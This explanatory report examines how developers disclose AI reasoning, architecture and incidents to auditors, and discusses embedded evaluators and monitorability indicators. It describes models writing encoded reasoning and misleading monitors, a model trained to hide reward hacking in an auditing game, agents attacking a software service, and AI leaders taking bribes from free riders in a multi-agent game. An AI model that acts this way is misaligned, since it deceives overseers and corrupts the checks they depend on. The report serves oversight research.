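Any measure that training optimises can stop measuring what people cared about. Here it could happen in several ways.

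The model could learn to state its answer in the chain of thought without explaining it. Reasoning that says only "so I will write 6 GW" predicts the output perfectly, so the formula alone would reward it as much as a full account. Such reasoning would not help a monitor judge whether the projects are built. In the October experiments, the reasoning came to influence the answer more, which is some evidence that the model wasn't only learning to repeat its answer.

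The model could also write in a code. The same model writes the text and makes the predictions, so the reward doesn't require the text to be readable by a person. One of Anwar and colleagues' models did this in February, but it was also rewarded for misleading its monitor, so the danger may be small under ordinary training. A developer could reduce the danger further by having a different model make some of the predictions, though this brings back an outside reader that the first model can learn to manipulate.

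The repair may not last. The reward can make Astra explain a sum that it could have done without writing anything down, but Astra still doesn't need the explanation to get the answer, so later training for speed could remove the habit.

As with any other repair, the developer should judge the result with a monitor and tests that played no part in the training. If the information score rises but the separate monitor does no better, the model has learned to raise the score without making its reasoning more informative.

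OpenAI is looking for training that encourages openness without encouraging concealment, investigating whether it can reverse Astra's control over its own reasoning, and developing monitors that read activations. It says it is uncertain whether these efforts will be enough as its models become more capable.

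## What is lost when developers withhold access

OpenAI could measure the drop in Astra's monitorability because its staff can read the model's raw reasoning. If the energy ministry's operator rented the same model, it would get at most summaries of that reasoning and could not repeat the measurement. The raw text exists, unlike reasoning that a model never wrote down, and the developer decides who may read it.

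### What outsiders can see today

The table describes hosted models, not open-weight ones.

| Evidence | Users and operators | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A summary or nothing | Sometimes the raw text, under an agreement |
| Activations and weights | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Architecture | Whatever the developer publishes | Sometimes details that bear on a risk assessment |
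| Training data | A general description of the sources | Usually the same description |
| Incident records | The developer's own account | Selected records, under an agreement |

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) checked what the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had disclosed by mid-October and found that all three give outsiders only partial access to raw reasoning and architecture. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning if a specific assessment needs it. Anthropic would "generally seek" to give evaluators architectural details that are highly relevant to a risk, but warns that such details leak easily. There is a precedent for fuller access in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Davies and Bearman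 note that participants shared internal models along with their raw reasoning.

Developers describe training data only in broad categories. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the data for Claude 4, which lists public web pages, third-party data, data from labelling services and paid contractors, conversations of users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Nobody could tell from such a list whether training had rewarded a model for counting planned projects as finished.

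Outsiders usually learn of incidents when a company reports them. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions an exception, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026 that independent researchers discovered months later. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through several failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, including grading pressure on chains of thought and a case in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. An outsider can't tell from such a list how many failures the company missed.

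### What changes when auditors see more

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game to see whether investigators could find a hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams, none of which knew the objective, had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

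The result is only weak evidence that access matters. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which made the difference. The training data was unusually helpful because it included documents describing the scoring flaws. A developer whose model picked up a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents.

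Some reviewers of risk assessments have seen material that the public has not, so their reviews can show what the public misses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because the company monitors how they are used internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

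Good monitoring may keep the risk low even as models improve. But if the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the protection weakens with each new model, and the company needs to repair its monitoring first. A reader of the public version would have had less reason to ask for that repair.

Private evidence also gave a clearer picture of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It considered a factor above 2 plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was defensible,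 but a reader could easily have assumed a factor of 1.3. METR, which had access to the private report and other unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February risk report had mistakenly counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

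In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but the extra evidence changed METR's view of why it was low and how close the company was to a threshold. These judgements come from one evaluator looking at one company, and readers can't check them against the material Anthropic withheld.

### The case for withholding

The commercial reason for withholding reasoning is that rivals can train on it. Another model learns almost nothing from Agent 3's answer, "6 GW", but from a few thousand tokens of working it can learn how to read a plan, convert units and check dates. A competitor that collects millions of such examples gets much of the benefit of expensive training without paying for it. There is also a safety argument, because easy copying spreads abilities to developers who may have weaker safeguards, and details of how a company speeds up its research could help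 everyone else speed up too.

Some evidence is dangerous to share. Davies and Bearman point out that a model's reasoning can contain hazardous information that its final answer leaves out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information about the company's safety work could be useful to malicious actors. For example, a list of attacks that its monitors missed would show an attacker what to try. Future models might also learn from the list, since training data now includes a lot of writing about monitoring.

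Privacy also limits what developers can publish. A developer that hosts thousands of customers holds many confidential records like the ministry's. Removing names doesn't always make these records anonymous, because a plan for a particular battery site may identify the site's owner.

The least obvious reason for withholding a model's reasoning is that showing it to users could make it less reliable for monitoring. Users would see the model ramble, consider bad ideas and sometimes insult them, so the developer would be tempted to train the reasoning to look presentable. Like a penalty for suspicious reasoning, that training might teach the model to leave its intentions out of the text. OpenAI gave a version of this argument in 2024 when it introduced its first reasoning model. It wanted to monitor unaltered reasoning, and did not want to show users text that it had not trained to be acceptable.

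These are strong reasons against publishing everything, but most of them are weaker when the reader is an auditor. An auditor bound by contract won't train a rival model and doesn't need polished prose. Leaks are still a real risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but every additional organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target.

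### When the agents can see the monitoring

Developers and operators have to decide what to show the agents as well as what to show people, and an experiment from November 2026 suggests that showing agents everything can do harm. For *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents shared a pool of points and one of them, the leader, could fine the others.

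In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Without fines or payments between agents, an agent that contributed c points earned

10 − c + ρC

where C is the total contribution and ρ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With ρ at 0.5, five full contributors earn 25 points each. If one of them contributes nothing, it earns 30 and the others earn 20. The group loses 15 points overall, but the free rider gains 5, which is why the leader needs the power to fine.

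Agents could also offer the leader private payments. In some games, the researchers replaced one member with a free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point per round. In half the games, all agents saw past contributions, fines, offers to the leader, and whether the leader accepted them.

When a free rider doesn't contribute, the group loses that contribution. The table shows how much the group lost beyond this, in percentage points. A negative figure means the group made up part of the missing contribution.

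| What the leader had to maximise | GPT-5.6 Luna, no history | GPT-5.6 Luna, history shown | Claude Haiku 5.5, no history | Claude Haiku 5.5, history shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own earnings | 2.3 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Its own and the group's earnings | 6.3 | 16.5 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Both, with the group's taking priority | 9.0 | 10.9 | −2.6 | 11.6 |

The extra loss was larger with the history in every row, but for different reasons in the two models. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders less when the free riders paid them. In games without the planted free rider or the history, leaders that cared only about their own earnings fined non-paying free riders 7.7 points on average and paying ones 1.8. Members who got away with free riding by bribing the leader did it again in the next round 75% of the time without the history and 94% with it. Under leaders told to put the group first,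 however, the rate fell from 83% without the history to 63% with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever offered bribes, but their leaders tended to punish too much, and the fines added to the group's losses.

When members could choose their own behaviour, disclosure had mixed effects on contributions. It clearly did harm when one member persistently free rode, perhaps because the others could see that the free rider benefited. Members could not remove the leader or overrule its decisions. Baltaji and Varshney point out that disclosure doesn't give observers the power to hold an authority accountable.

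The experiment used two models in an artificial game, and no person saw the history or acted on it. It is therefore evidence against broadcasting enforcement records to the agents subject to enforcement, but not against giving them to an engineer who can replace a corrupt leader.

### Who should see what

Disclosure helps correction when the person who receives the evidence can act on it and has little to gain from exploiting it. For the ministry's system, that suggests a division like this:

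| Who | What they should see | What to keep from them, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | The rules, and corrections to their own work | Records of what the monitor missed, which show what goes unpunished |
| The ministry's official | Each figure's status, date and source | Raw reasoning, which the developer might then polish |
| The operator's engineer | The full trace, the monitor's alarms and what became of them | Other customers' records |
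| An outside auditor | Raw reasoning, architecture, relevant training records, incident files and missed cases | Personal details that the audit doesn't need |
| The public | Test results, auditors' conclusions and a description of what is missing | Private data, and details that would help attackers or rivals |

The access in the engineer's row is currently the hardest to achieve. The operator has a direct interest in finding the fault, and the reasoning concerns its own agents, but the developer can't easily tell an honest customer from one that collects reasoning to train a rival model. As a compromise, the developer could keep the raw text for a fixed period and let an auditor read it if the operator reports a serious fault.

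### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some auditors have worked inside the companies they assess. Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members and uses the company's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication.

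Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what outside testers missed when they received only a finished model shortly before its release. They could not see how the company had used the model internally or whether its monitors covered every use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Apollo notes that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

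Giving evaluators deeper access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Evaluators who see more sensitive material will probably face more redactions, since more of what they learn is worth hiding. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

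Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trust of this kind isn't enough, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant's signature is useful because accountants largely agree on how to audit a company. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, outsiders need the evidence to check the reasoning and develop better methods. METR's assessment illustrates her point, since it describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and other researchers might have offered more.

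OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

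Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's project, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Every such agreement should include that right, because otherwise a narrow investigation that found nothing could look like a clean result.

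In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its reviews show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which partly answers the worry about independence. The lack of authority is harder to answer, because an embedded evaluator can detect problems but only the company can order them fixed.

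### Common measures and the EU's code

Companies could also publish the same few measurements for every model. At the ICML conference in July 2026, an earlier version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed four, along with third-party access to raw reasoning:

- Naturalness is how far the reasoning stays in readable human language, measured by the share of its tokens that count as human language.
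- Faithfulness is how well the reasoning reflects what the model computed. It requires several tests, such as planting hints, altering the reasoning, and rewording it to see whether the exact words carried hidden content.
- Detection is the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor.
- Uplift is how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of sabotage from the actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If the uplift drops to 5 points for the next model, either the reasoning has become less useful or monitoring of actions has improved. A fall in the combined detection rate to 65% would suggest the first explanation, while a rise to 90% would suggest the second.

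In November, Davies and Bearman made access to raw reasoning a fifth indicator and added details of the architecture, because a model can keep writing reasoning that it no longer needs. They also changed the measure of naturalness to a 0 to 4 rating of how easily a person can follow the text. Their audit gave all three developers full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. They conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each. That is somewhat generous, because no developer fully reported any indicator except uplift. Even the uplift figures are hard to compare, because each company uses its own tasks and scores.

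Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing tests so that developers can use the best available method and have no fixed target to train for. But a developer can choose the test that makes its model look best. Requiring one shared test, with cases that an outside body keeps secret and replaces regularly, would allow comparisons and make gaming harder. Publishing results also does not always change what a developer does. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway.

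According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the 2025 request that developers evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. A filing can contain details that a company would not publish. Unlike METR, the AI Office can also demand documents and access to a model under the AI Act. How much this helps will depend on whether the office's staff can interpret the filings and are willing to use those powers.

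These indicators all describe one model at a time. A model could do well on every one and still run in a system like the ministry's, where the error shows up only when someone compares agent 3's document with agent 8's total. No developer can report that comparison for the operator, so the operator has to keep the records that make it possible.
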